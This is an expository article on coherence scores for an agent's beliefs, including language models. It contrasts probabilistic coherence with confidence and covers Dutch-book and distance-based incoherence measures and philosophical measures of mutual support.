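# Coherence scores for an agent's beliefs: how they are defined and whether they measure consistency or confidence

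## What a coherence score is meant to measure

A coherence score is a single number that rates how well an agent's beliefs fit together. The agent may be a person, a committee or an AI system such as a language model (a program that produces text by predicting what comes next). Philosophers, statisticians and AI researchers have proposed such scores, but they disagree about what it means for beliefs to fit together. Some scores fall when an agent contradicts itself. Others rise when its beliefs make one another more likely. Some also rise when the agent merely becomes surer of its answers, which is different from both consistency and mutual support.

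The difference has practical consequences because software increasingly acts on the probabilities that models supply. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes pipelines that flag a claim when the model's probability for it crosses a threshold. In the paper's example, a model gives a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the evidence supports a claim, and 0.6 when asked whether the evidence fails to support it. The outcome then depends on which question the designer chose. Researchers have also begun to compare models by their coherence. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models, the most capable of their time, against the law of total probability, which says that the probability of an event equals the average of its probabilities in each possible circumstance, weighted by how probable each circumstance is. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models, but interpreting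 that spread requires knowing what the score measures.

### Credences and distributions

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A credence of 0.5 leans neither way. Credences are one visible part of an agent's world model, which is whatever in the agent represents how things are and what follows from what. To measure a language model's credences, researchers need a readout, which is a procedure that turns the model's output or internal state into a number, for instance by asking it to state a probability.

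A set of credences is probabilistically coherent when at least one probability distribution matches all of them at once. A distribution gives each possible case a share of 0 or more, and the shares add up to 1. For example, a plant with one valve, which is open or closed, and one pump, which is running or stopped, has four possible cases. The probability of a proposition is the total share of the cases in which it is true.

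A coherence score has to take a whole set of beliefs as its input, because credences can be inconsistent together even when every pair of them is consistent. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that a valve is open, 0.7 that a pump is running, and 0.2 that both are true. Any two of these credences fit some probability distribution, but all three together do not, because the probability that the valve is open or the pump is running would have to be 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.2 = 1.1. If the agent raises its credence that both are true to 0.3, this total falls to 1 and the three credences are coherent.

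The set also has to belong to one agent. This requires care with language models, because the same model can answer as a cautious doctor in one conversation and as a stockbroker in the next. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends fixing a role for each batch of questions and testing coherence within that role. It is not clear that answers from different roles should agree.

Logical consistency is a coarser notion because it applies to beliefs that an agent either has or lacks. A set of such beliefs is consistent when they could all be true together. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask what conditions an internal state of a language model must meet to count as a belief. They require all-or-nothing beliefs to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and degrees of belief to obey the probability axioms.

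Once a cut-off turns credences into beliefs, an agent can meet one of these requirements and fail the other. Suppose an agent believes any proposition to which it gives a credence above 0.65. It knows that exactly one of three tanks leaks, and it has credence 1/3 in each tank being the one. Those credences are coherent. But the agent has credence 2/3 that any given tank is sound, so it believes of each tank that it is sound, which is inconsistent with its belief that one of them leaks. An agent with credence 0.6 that the valve is open and 0.6 that it is closed believes neither proposition, so it has no inconsistent beliefs about the valve, but its credences fit no probability distribution because they sum to more than 1.

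### Two senses of "coherence"

The use of "coherence" for credences that obey the probability axioms comes from probability theory. In *La prévision*, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937) treated a person's credences as betting odds and called them coherent if no opponent could combine bets at those odds so that the person was sure to lose. Such a combination is now called a Dutch book. Frank Ramsey had independently reached a similar view in England. Philosophers use "probabilism" for the resulting position that a rational agent's credences obey the laws of probability. Probabilism puts very little constraint on any single credence. A person may think rain tomorrow almost certain or almost impossible, as long as their credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.

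Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justification, mean something else by "coherence". They start from a regress. If a belief needs a reason, and that reason is itself a belief, then it needs a reason too. Foundationalists stop the regress at beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. Coherentists deny that justification runs in a line. According to Erik Olsson's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laurence BonJour argued in a 1985 book that justification belongs primarily to a whole system of beliefs, and that a system is justified by being sufficiently coherent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, he also required justified beliefs to meet an internalist condition, concerning the believer's own perspective, and he exempted a priori beliefs, which do not rest on experience.

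Coherentists have mostly understood coherence as mutual support, the degree to which the propositions in a set make one another more probable. In 1934, A. C. Ewing set a stricter requirement, that each belief in a coherent set follow logically from the others taken together. Hardly any everyday set of beliefs meets it. Olsson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of John, who was at the scene of a robbery, owns a gun of the type the robber used, and deposited a large sum in his bank account the next day. None of these facts follows from the other two, yet they plainly cohere. C. I. Lewis's 1946 definition covers this case because it requires only that the rest of the set raise the probability of each member. The gun and the deposit make it more likely that John committed the robbery, and so more likely that he was at the scene.

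BonJour's own account used five criteria: logical consistency, probabilistic consistency, the number and strength of inferential connections between beliefs, the absence of subsystems isolated from one another, and the absence of unexplained anomalies. A system could do well on some of these and badly on others, and BonJour said little about how to combine them into one verdict. The third criterion also favours large systems, because more beliefs allow more connections. Dividing the number of connections by the number of beliefs would be one way to correct for this. The ordinary meaning of "coherent" doesn't settle these questions, so anyone who wants a single score has to decide how to answer them.

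A set of credences can be coherent in de Finetti's sense even when the propositions are unrelated, as "the valve is open" and "today is Tuesday" usually are. It can even be coherent in de Finetti's sense and incoherent in the sense of mutual support. An agent with credence 0.9 that the valve is open and 0.1 that it is closed satisfies the probability axioms, but the two propositions don't support each other because each rules out the other. The two senses are still connected, because modern measures of mutual support start with a probability function that obeys the axioms and use it to calculate how the propositions bear on one another.

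### Confidence, accuracy and calibration

Confidence concerns how extreme a credence is. For a yes-or-no proposition with credence p, a convenient measure is max(p, 1 − p), which runs from 0.5 for an agent with no leaning to 1 for one that is certain either way. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses the natural extension to questions with many possible answers, defining confidence as the largest credence the agent gives to any of them. When an agent's answers are used in place of stated credences, confidence can also mean how strongly those answers concentrate on one option.

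Accuracy is closeness to the truth. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each credence and the truth value of its proposition, with true counted as 1 and false as 0. Lower scores are better. Computing the score requires knowing the facts, but testing coherence does not. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of the number of stars in the Milky Way. We don't know whether it is even or odd, but we know it is one or the other, so an agent's credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1.

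Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated if, among all the propositions to which she gives 0.7, 70% turn out to be true. This is a good property, but it is easier to achieve than it sounds. Matta and colleagues point out that a model that is right 70% of the time could give 0.7 to every answer it produces and be perfectly calibrated, without helping anyone sort its good answers from its bad ones. The same rule is also incoherent, because it would give three rival answers to one question 0.7 each, for a total of 2.1, when their probabilities can't sum to more than 1. The calibration test misses this because it covers only the answers the model produces. Calibration also depends on which questions are included. If we keep only the questions the model got wrong, the same 0.7 is badly miscalibrated.

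### Three agents and a valve

For example, a valve is either open or closed, and three agents each give one credence to "the valve is open" and another to "the valve is closed".

| Agent | Open | Closed | Sum | Average confidence | Brier score if open | Brier score if closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
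| Decided | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Only the contradictory agent is incoherent, because its two credences should sum to 1 but sum to 1.8. The undecided agent's credences don't conflict, and having no view about the valve may be sensible when it has no information. The decided agent is equally coherent and much more confident. Its accuracy depends on the state of the valve. Its Brier score is close to perfect if the valve is open, but worse than the contradictory agent's if the valve is closed. The table doesn't show calibration, because assessing it would require many valves.

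A developer might compute max(p, 1 − p) for every answer and call the average "coherence". This average measures decisiveness but gives no information about coherence, because it handles each answer separately and never compares the credence in "open" with the credence in "closed". It is 0.9 for the contradictory agent, 0.5 for the undecided one and 0.9 for the decided one. The contradictory agent therefore gets the same score as a coherent agent that is just as confident, and the undecided agent, which is also coherent, gets the lowest score only because it is unsure. The label can seem apt because an agent that answers firmly can give the impression of having a settled picture of the world.

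The score above is an invented example, but "coherence" and "confidence" do appear together in real products. Galileo, a company that sells evaluation tools, offers a metric called *Reasoning Coherence*, which scores an AI agent's reasoning steps from 0 to 100. A language model acts as judge and looks for contradictions, circular logic and unjustified jumps, and the software converts its yes-or-no verdicts into what the documentation calls a "confidence score". The calculation does not use the agent's own credences, so the metric differs from the averaged score above, and it may well detect real contradictions. Someone who saw only the two words side by side could easily mistake it for a measure of how sure the agent was.

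A coherence score must change when the logical fit between an agent's beliefs changes and confidence does not, and it must not change merely because confidence does. We can test a score against this requirement using the three agents. The contradictory and decided agents have the same average confidence, but their beliefs differ in logical fit, so they should get different scores. The undecided and decided agents differ in confidence, but their beliefs fit together equally well, so they should get the same score. Average confidence fails the test because it gives the first pair the same score and the second pair different scores.

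The test has to be adapted slightly for mutual support, where "fit" means how far the propositions favour one another. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 that the valve is open and 0.5 that the pump is running. Its credence that both are true could be 0.5, if neither ever happens without the other, 0.25, if they are independent, or 0, if they exclude each other. The agent's confidence in each of the two original propositions is 0.5 in all three cases, but a measure of support should still fall from the first case to the last.

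The simplest score that gives the right result in the valve example is the gap between the sum of the two credences and 1, which is 0.8 for the contradictory agent and 0 for both of the others. Li and colleagues use the average of this gap over many pairs of a statement and its negation as their main measure. They also warn that confidence can still affect the score, because answers near 0 or 1 leave little room for a gap, so a more confident system can look more coherent without being so. Credences of 0.98 and 0.04 give a gap of only 0.02, while 0.60 and 0.55 give a gap of 0.15, and some of that difference may be due to how extreme the numbers are. The warning applies when the two answers fall on opposite sides of 0.5. Two extreme answers on the same side, like those of the contradictory agent, produce nearly the largest possible gap. Matta and colleagues describe a related effect for chains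 of questions, where the credence in the whole should equal the product of the credences in the steps. An agent that reports certainty about everything passes automatically, because 1 times 1 is 1.

A further difficulty with the second half of the test is that "equal fit" is obvious only when the fit is perfect. Credences of 0.6 and 0.6 sum to 1.2, as do credences of 0.9 and 0.3, so the two pairs are equally incoherent by the simple gap, although the second is more confident on average. Li and colleagues also report a secondary measure that replaces each credence p with its logit, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and takes the absolute value of the sum, which is 0 for a coherent pair. By that measure the first pair is off by about 0.81 and the second by about 1.35. Neither measure is clearly wrong, since they weight errors near 0 and 1 differently. Perfectly coherent agents should all receive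 the same score however confident they are, but the ranking of agents that fall short depends on how the shortfall is measured.

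## Measuring departures from the probability axioms

The gap between the sum of two credences and 1 works as a score only for a proposition and its negation. An agent that answers questions about a valve, a pump and their combinations has to meet several conditions at once. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) uses the weather to illustrate two kinds of condition, an equation and an upper limit. P(warm) + P(rainy) − P(warm and rainy) must equal P(warm or rainy), so any three of these credences fix the fourth. Even if the agent has no credence in "warm or rainy", the left-hand side cannot exceed 1, because no probability can. The earlier credences about the valve and the pump broke the second kind of condition because they implied a total of 1.1.

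Researchers have mainly measured departures from the probability axioms by calculating either how much money a bettor could be certain to win from the agent or how far the agent's credences would have to move to become coherent. The most common versions of the two calculations give the same number.

### De Finetti's theorem

The betting approach treats an agent's credence p in a proposition as the fair price of a ticket that pays 1 if the proposition is true and nothing if it is false, and assumes the agent will buy or sell tickets at that price. De Finetti's theorem states that, for any finite collection of propositions, an agent's credences in them fit some probability distribution if and only if no Dutch book against the agent exists.

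The contradictory agent from the valve example has credence 0.9 that the valve is open and 0.9 that it is closed. A bettor can exploit these credences as follows.

1. The bettor sells the agent half a ticket on "open", which pays 0.50 if the valve is open. The agent pays 0.45.
2. The bettor sells the agent half a ticket on "closed", again for 0.45, and has now collected 0.90.
3. The valve is either open or closed, so exactly one of the half-tickets wins, and the bettor pays out 0.50.

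The bettor keeps 0.40 whatever the state of the valve. The bettor buys tickets instead of selling them when the credences sum to less than 1. With credences of 0.4 and 0.3, half a ticket on each side costs 0.35 in total and returns 0.50.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a similar recipe for each probability axiom. The additivity axiom requires that, when A and B cannot both be true, the credence in "A or B" equal the sum of the credences in A and in B. If the agent's credence in "A or B" is too low, the bettor sells the agent separate tickets on A and on B and buys a ticket on "A or B" from the agent. The payouts cancel in every case, and the bettor keeps the difference in price. If the credence is too high, the bettor reverses all three trades.

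Coherent credences are safe from Dutch books. If an agent's credences match a probability distribution, every ticket costs exactly its expected payout under that distribution. Any combination of bets then has an expected profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every possible case. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved this half of the theorem in 1955. The other half, that every incoherent agent is open to a Dutch book, follows from the derivation below.

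The Dutch book theorem does not predict that incoherent agents lose money. An agent can decline to bet, and a bettor who took the opposite side of every trade in a Dutch book would give the agent a sure gain (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This hardly matters for measurement. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) applies the theorem to forecasts that nobody can trade and treats the "profit" purely as a measure of how incoherent the forecasts are.

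### Dividing the loss by the size of the bets

The size of a guaranteed loss depends on the stakes as well as on the credences. If the bettor sells the contradictory agent ten tickets on each side instead of half a ticket, the agent loses 8 instead of 0.40, although its beliefs have not changed. Larger stakes can increase the loss without limit. A measure of incoherence therefore has to divide the loss by the size of the bets, which can be defined in several ways.

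Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, compare three ways to size a single bet. The agent's escrow is the most that the agent could lose on it, which is the deposit the agent would need to cover the bet. The bettor's escrow is the most that the bettor could lose. The "neutral" size is the stake, which is the amount printed on the ticket. When the agent buys a ticket worth 1 for 0.9, its own escrow is 0.9, the bettor's is 0.1 and the stake is 1. (They call the agent the "bookie" and its opponent the "gambler". Other writers use "bookie" for the opponent.)

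A Dutch book contains several bets, so their sizes have to be combined. Schervish and his co-authors consider the sum and the maximum, the two extremes among the rules that satisfy their conditions. They insist on sizing each bet separately before combining, because bets placed together partly cancel, and that cancellation reveals the incoherence. Three ways to size a bet and two rules for combining sizes give six measures. For each measure, the bettor chooses the stakes that make the ratio of loss to size as large as possible.

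| Size of the bets | Credences 0.6 and 0.6 | Credences 0.9 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's escrow, sum | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Bettor's escrow, sum | 0.25 | 4.00 |
| Stake, sum | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Agent's escrow, maximum | 0.33 | 0.89 |
| Bettor's escrow, maximum | 0.50 | 8.00 |
| Stake, maximum | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Schervish and colleagues calculate the two stake-based figures for credences of 0.6 in both a proposition and its negation. The other figures follow from the same definitions.

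Measures based on the bettor's escrow are very sensitive to extreme credences. Between the two columns, they rise by a factor of 16, while the stake-based measures rise by a factor of 4, as does the gap between the sum of the credences and 1. A bettor who sells tickets at 0.9 risks only 0.1 on each, so the denominator shrinks. At credences of 1 and 1, the bettor risks nothing and the ratio has no finite value. The escrow-based measures therefore partly reflect the agent's confidence.

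The agent's escrow has a different defect, which appears with impossible propositions. An agent with credence 0.001 in an impossibility will pay 0.001 for a worthless ticket and lose all of it, so its rate of loss is 1. The rate is also 1 for an agent with credence 0.5, but it drops abruptly to 0 when the credence reaches 0. The stake-based measures give 0.001 and 0.5 for these two agents, which seems much more sensible. Schervish and colleagues acknowledge that the neutral versions have the better mathematical properties, but they had found no practical interpretation for them and continued to consider all six.

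They also apply the idea to someone who never states a credence. In their example, a statistician always tests a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, however noisy the measurements are. When the measurements have a standard deviation of 1, that test is the best choice for a person whose prior probability for the hypothesis is 0.7586, but when the standard deviation is 2, the prior has to be 0.6676. The precision of an instrument is no evidence about the hypothesis, so the statistician is acting on two incompatible probabilities. With the agent's escrows summed, the greatest rate of loss is about 0.083.

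### The linear program and its dual

Andrews and Sarkar divide by the sum of the stakes and call the result the arbitrage profit. They use it to score language models' forecasts of stock returns.

- E₁, …, Eₙ are the events that the agent has credences in.
- ω₁, …, ωₘ are the atoms, the finest outcomes that the events can distinguish. The valve and the pump give four.
- Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event Eᵢ is true in atom ωⱼ, and 0 if it is false.
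- pᵢ is the agent's credence in Eᵢ.
- bᵢ is the bettor's stake on Eᵢ. A positive stake buys tickets from the agent and a negative stake sells them.

A stake of bᵢ costs bᵢpᵢ and returns bᵢ if the event is true, so the bettor's profit on it in atom ωⱼ is bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ). The arbitrage profit is

ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], subject to Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The bettor divides one unit of stake among the events to make the profit in the worst atom as large as possible. This can be written as a linear program that maximises the guaranteed profit t, subject to the profit in every atom being at least t. Writing each stake as an amount bought minus an amount sold makes the limit on total stakes linear too, so standard software can solve the problem.

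Andrews and Sarkar show in three steps that the arbitrage profit also equals a distance. Let π be any probability distribution over the atoms, and let (Mπ)ᵢ be the probability that π gives to Eᵢ.

1. An average of the bettor's profits across atoms can never be lower than the profit in the worst atom. Minimising over distributions π therefore gives the same answer as minimising over single atoms, and the profit to be minimised becomes Σᵢ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ).
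2. This expression is linear in b when π is fixed and linear in π when b is fixed, and the permitted values of each form a closed, bounded, convex set. Under these conditions the minimax theorem allows the maximum and the minimum to change places, so the bettor can choose b after seeing π.
3. For a known π, a unit of stake on Eᵢ earns at most |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|. The bettor does best by putting the whole unit on the event with the largest gap.

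The result is

ℓ(p) = min over π of [ maxᵢ |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ| ].

So the arbitrage profit is the smallest d for which the agent could become coherent by changing each credence by at most d. For credences of 0.9 and 0.9, the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Each credence moves by 0.4, which is the profit the bettor made above. The equality also proves the missing half of de Finetti's theorem, because if no distribution matches the credences, the smallest d is greater than zero and the bettor is guaranteed a profit.

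Their published example is a particularly incoherent set of answers. A language model estimated the probability that a stock's next daily return, measured in units of its recent standard deviation, would fall in several ranges. It gave 0.4000 for the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 for the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 for the range from −1 to 1. The first two ranges make up the third, but their probabilities sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 too low. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one. The payouts cancel wherever the return falls, leaving the bettor with a third of 0.0334, or about 0.011 per unit staked. In terms of distance, raising both of the smaller probabilities by about 0.011 and lowering the largest by the same amount would make the answers coherent.

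Dividing by the number of propositions the bettor trades on makes the arbitrage profit lower when the same numerical conflict is spread over more answers. If an agent's credences in a proposition and its negation fell short of 1 by 0.0334, the profit would be 0.0167, because the bettor would need two tickets. For the agent whose credences about the valve and the pump implied a total of 1.1, the profit is 0.033, because the bettor has to trade on three propositions.

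The calculation requires the researcher to know the logical relations between the events, because they determine M. "Nothing is both red and green all over" is a necessary truth but not a truth of logic, and a researcher who enters it as an ordinary proposition will not detect that a credence of 0.9 in it is too low. The calculation can also grow large, because the number of atoms can double with every new basic proposition. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, note that checking coherence is NP-complete in general, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Solvers that add atoms only when needed can still handle thousands of probabilities.

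### Other distances

An agent's incoherence can be measured as the distance from its credences to the nearest coherent ones. That distance can be the largest change to any single credence, the sum of the absolute changes (the Manhattan distance), or the sum of the squared changes (the squared Euclidean distance).

A fourth is relative entropy, or Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It applies to a single credence if we treat the credence as a distribution over "true" and "false". If the agent's credence is p and its coherent replacement is c, the relative entropy is c ln(c/p) + (1 − c) ln((1 − c)/(1 − p)). The total for a set of credences is the sum of their relative entropies.

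The table compares the four measures on three agents. Each agent has credences in "the valve is open", "the valve is closed", "the pump is running" and "the pump is stopped", listed in that order. The score in each column is the smallest value that any coherent set of replacement credences can give.

| Credences | Largest change | Sum of changes | Sum of squares | Relative entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
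| 0.6, 0.6, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.082 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.067 |

The agent in the first row contradicts itself only about the valve, while the agent in the second row contradicts itself about both the valve and the pump. Every score doubles from the first row to the second except the largest change, which stays the same because a maximum does not depend on the number of violations.

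A sum has the opposite problem, since it grows with the number of questions. Suppose an agent gives 0.51 to each side of fifty unrelated yes-or-no questions. Each pair is off by only 0.02, but the changes sum to 1.0. The contradictory agent, with its 0.9 and 0.9, gets a lower sum of 0.8. By the largest change, the first agent scores 0.01 and the contradictory agent 0.4. Sums can be compared between agents only if the agents answered the same questions.

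Only relative entropy separates the agents in the first and third rows. It counts a change near 0 or 1 more heavily than the same change near 0.5, so it gives the more confident agent the worse score, as the logit measure did for the same two pairs. If an agent is certain of both a proposition and its negation, its relative entropy is infinite. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) deals with a similar problem by raising any probability below 0.000001 to that value before using relative entropy to compare a language model's probabilities with a correct Bayesian calculation. Relative entropy also depends on which distribution comes first, so it isn't strictly a distance.

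Squaring gives large changes more weight. A change of 0.4 contributes sixteen times as much as a change of 0.1, compared with four times in a plain sum. Squaring also picks out a single nearest set of coherent credences. If an agent has credence 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, squaring selects 0.5 and 0.5. The plain sum makes 0.4 and 0.6 equally close, so it measures the incoherence but doesn't determine how to correct it.

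Another argument for squares and relative entropy is that both come from strictly proper scoring rules. These are accuracy measures, such as the Brier score, by which an agent expects to do best if it reports its actual credence. *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* (2022) defends such rules over Dutch-book loss as measures of how useful credences are for action. This raises the separate question of whether an agent benefits from becoming more coherent.

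### Staffel's comparison

In 2015, the philosopher Julia Staffel compared three kinds of measure: a qualitative measure by Lyle Zynda, the Dutch-book measures of Schervish and his co-authors, and distance measures. She wanted to capture an agent's overall incoherence, so that Bayesians could say what it means for ordinary people to approach an ideal that none of them meets.

Zynda's 1996 measure depends on which parts of an agent's credences are coherent, and not on the size of the errors elsewhere. An agent whose credences are all very slightly wrong therefore scores badly. Zynda recognised this and regarded numerical closeness to coherence as a separate notion, but Staffel thought a measure of overall incoherence had to include it.

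She objects to dividing by the sum of the stakes because the worst inconsistency then masks the others. In one example, an agent has credence 0.6 in a proposition, 0.5 in its negation, and 0.9 in a tautology, a statement that logic guarantees to be true. The bettor can guarantee 0.1 per unit staked by buying tickets on the tautology, but only 0.05 per unit by selling tickets on the other two propositions. Doing both with equal stakes gives 0.2 on three units, or about 0.067 per unit. So the bettor maximises the rate by trading on the tautology alone, and the arbitrage profit is 0.1. If the agent corrects the other two credences to 0.5 each, its score is still 0.1, so the measure is of little use for judging whether a piece of reasoning improved someone's beliefs.

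Staffel preferred a measure that adds up the losses from separate inconsistencies. *Updating Incoherent Credences* (De Bona and Staffel, 2021) describes the version she defends. The bettor may stake up to 1 on each proposition, with no limit on the total, and the score is the largest loss the bettor can guarantee. This is the "stake, maximum" measure in the table of normalisations, because dividing by the largest stake is equivalent to capping each stake at 1. In the tautology example, it gives 0.2 before the correction and 0.1 after.

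This measure equals the sum of changes, as De Bona and Finger proved. The argument is the same as for the arbitrage profit until the last step. With a separate limit on each proposition, the bettor no longer has to choose the largest gap and can stake a full unit on every event, so the profit is the sum of all the gaps. They also proved that limiting the total stake gives the largest single change, the result that Andrews and Sarkar use. The two ways of measuring incoherence had developed in separate fields, with philosophers working on Dutch books and computer scientists on distances between probabilities. De Bona and Finger point out that artificial intelligence researchers had ignored the philosophers' proposals, although these correspond to measures of their own. (Robert Nau had already mentioned similar results in 1981.)

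They also corrected an earlier form of Staffel's measure, which allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. With those stakes, a bettor cannot guarantee a profit against some incoherent agents. For example, suppose that a plant runs exactly two of its three pumps when it is operating and none when it is not. An agent has credence 0.5 in each pump running and 0.7 in the plant operating. The three pump credences sum to 1.5, but they should sum to twice 0.7, or 1.4. To profit from this, the bettor must trade twice as many tickets on the plant as on each pump, which stakes of −1, 0 or 1 do not allow. If fractions are allowed, the bettor can sell half a ticket on each pump for 0.75 in total, buy one ticket on the plant for 0.70, and keep 0.05 in every case.

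### Requirements that conflict

Listing the properties that any good measure should have does not easily settle the choice, because De Bona and Finger found that three plausible properties on such a list, by the computer scientist Matthias Thimm, cannot all hold. "Consistency" requires the score to be 0 exactly when the credences are coherent. "Continuity" requires small changes in credences to produce small changes in the score. "Independence" requires the score to stay the same when a credence that belongs to no minimal conflict is removed. A minimal conflict is a set of credences that is incoherent but becomes coherent if any one member is removed.

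Their counterexample uses three credences:

- 0.5 + ε that the pump is running and the valve is open, where ε is a small positive number;
- 0.5 that the pump is running and the valve is closed;
- 0.8 that the pump is running.

(The original example is in symbols; the valve and pump are added here for illustration.) The top two credences conflict because they concern mutually exclusive cases but sum to more than 1. Each is compatible with the 0.8 on its own, so the 0.8 belongs to no minimal conflict, and by independence it can be removed without changing the score. As ε shrinks to 0, the remaining two credences become coherent, so by continuity the score must also shrink to 0. But when ε is 0, the full set is still incoherent, because the top two credences imply a credence of 1 that the pump is running, while the agent's is only 0.8. Consistency therefore requires a score above 0.

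De Bona and Finger give up independence, and their reason seems right. Independence makes sense if deleting beliefs is the only way to resolve a conflict, as in ordinary logic, but an agent can also adjust a credence slightly. In the example, the smallest adjustment that reconciles the top two credences still leaves them in conflict with the 0.8, so the 0.8 was not harmless. They propose a weaker requirement, that removing a credence must not change the score if that credence is compatible with every way of relaxing the set into coherence. Every distance in the family that includes the largest change, the sum of the changes and the Euclidean distance satisfies this requirement, as well as consistency and continuity.

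Within that family, only the sum guarantees that two separate sets of credences, scored together, get at least the total of their separate scores, and only the largest change always stays between 0 and 1. No measure can have both properties, so the choice depends on the purpose. The sum is better for tracking whether one agent improves on a fixed set of questions, since it reflects every correction, while the largest change is better for finding the worst exploitable contradiction.

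### Perfect scores

All these measures give a perfect score to any agent whose credences match some probability distribution, however strange. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecaster gives probability 1 to every event that includes this outcome and 0 to every other event. These credences match a distribution with all its weight on that outcome, so the forecaster's arbitrage profit is 0 on any set of questions. A forecaster who considers every outcome equally likely also scores 0, as does one who has studied the market carefully and has good estimates.

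A score of 0 can also result from the choice of questions. Andrews and Sarkar note that adding events can raise the arbitrage profit but never lower it. When they combined a model's forecasts for two stocks without asking any question that linked them, the score for the combined set was the larger of the two separate scores. If the propositions are all logically unrelated, as with the valve and the day of the week, any credences between 0 and 1 score 0 because there is no logical relation for them to violate.

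## Measuring how far beliefs support one another

Measures of mutual support assume a coherent probability distribution and rate how well a list of propositions fits together under it. If an agent's credences are incoherent, a researcher therefore has to make them coherent before applying these measures.

Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that the valve is open, 0.7 that the pump is running and 0.2 that both are true. One measure described below divides the credence that both are true by the product of the other two, which gives 0.48. These credences are incoherent, and replacing them with the nearest coherent ones by squared distance, about 0.57, 0.67 and 0.23, changes the score to 0.62. The score would then depend partly on the method used to repair the credences.

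### Three families of measure

In 1999, Tomoji Shogenji proposed comparing the probability that all the propositions are true with the probability this would have if they were independent, meaning that the truth of some made no difference to the probability of the rest. For two propositions A and B, his measure is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Independent propositions score 1, the neutral point. Scores above 1 indicate coherence and scores below 1 indicate incoherence, with a minimum of 0 and no maximum. For two propositions A and B, the ratio also equals P(A | B) / P(A), where P(A | B) is the probability of A given B. Assuming either proposition is true multiplies the probability of the other by this ratio.

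David Glass and Erik Olsson proposed a measure of overlap in 2002. If we picture each proposition as a region containing the cases in which it is true, the measure is the share of the combined region that the propositions have in common:

P(A and B) / P(A or B).

The score runs from 0, when the propositions exclude each other, to 1, when they are true in exactly the same cases. The definition does not specify a neutral point, where the propositions neither support nor undermine each other.

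The remaining family of coherence scores averages mutual support. Researchers choose a measure of how strongly one proposition supports another, apply it in both directions and take the mean. Three of these support measures have received the most attention.

- Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs (2007) favour the difference P(A | B) − P(A), which is positive when B raises the probability of A.
- Branden Fitelson (2003, corrected in 2004) compares how probable B is if A is true and if A is false: [P(B | A) − P(B | not A)] / [P(B | A) + P(B | not A)]. He sets the value to 1 when B entails A and to −1 when B rules A out.
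- Roche (2013), in *Coherence and probability*, uses P(A | B) itself, with 1 when a possible B entails A and 0 when B rules A out. The natural neutral point is 0.5.

Roche's choice measures absolute support, how probable A is given B, whereas the other two measure incremental support, how much difference B makes to the probability of A. If A was already almost certain, B can give it strong absolute support even if B is irrelevant to A.

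### From pairs to larger sets

Shogenji's measure and the overlap measure extend directly to more propositions. In both, the numerator becomes the probability that all of them are true. The denominator becomes the product of all their probabilities in Shogenji's measure, and the probability that at least one is true in the overlap measure. Douven and Meijs's average requires more calculation because they compare every group of propositions with every other group that shares no member with it. For A, B and C, this gives six comparisons between single propositions, three of one proposition given the other two, and three of two propositions given the remaining one. The score is the mean of these 12 values.

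For n propositions, the number of comparisons is 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. Each proposition can go into the supported group, the supporting group or neither, which makes 3ⁿ arrangements, and the other terms remove the arrangements that leave either group empty. Four propositions need 50 comparisons and six need 602.

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann devised an example that shows why the extension matters. Out of 100 animals, 49 are birds that do not live on the ground, 49 are ground-dwellers that are not birds, one is a penguin (a ground-dwelling bird) and one is neither. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety is a ground-dweller" fit together badly, but adding "Tweety is a penguin" removes the tension. Roche's measure rises from 0.02 to 0.51, because six of the 12 conditional probabilities are now 1 and the other six are 0.02. Shogenji's measure rises from 0.04 to 4. Overlap stays at 1/99, because one animal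 fits all the descriptions and 99 fit at least one, with or without the penguin claim.

This is a general defect of plain overlap. Koscholke and Schippers (2016), in *Against relative overlap measures of coherence*, prove that adding propositions can never raise the overlap, because a further proposition can only shrink the common region and enlarge the combined one. Meijs had proposed averaging the overlap of every subset with at least two members, but by that measure no set can be more coherent than its most coherent pair. Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann, in *New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence*, later defended a new version of overlap against this result.

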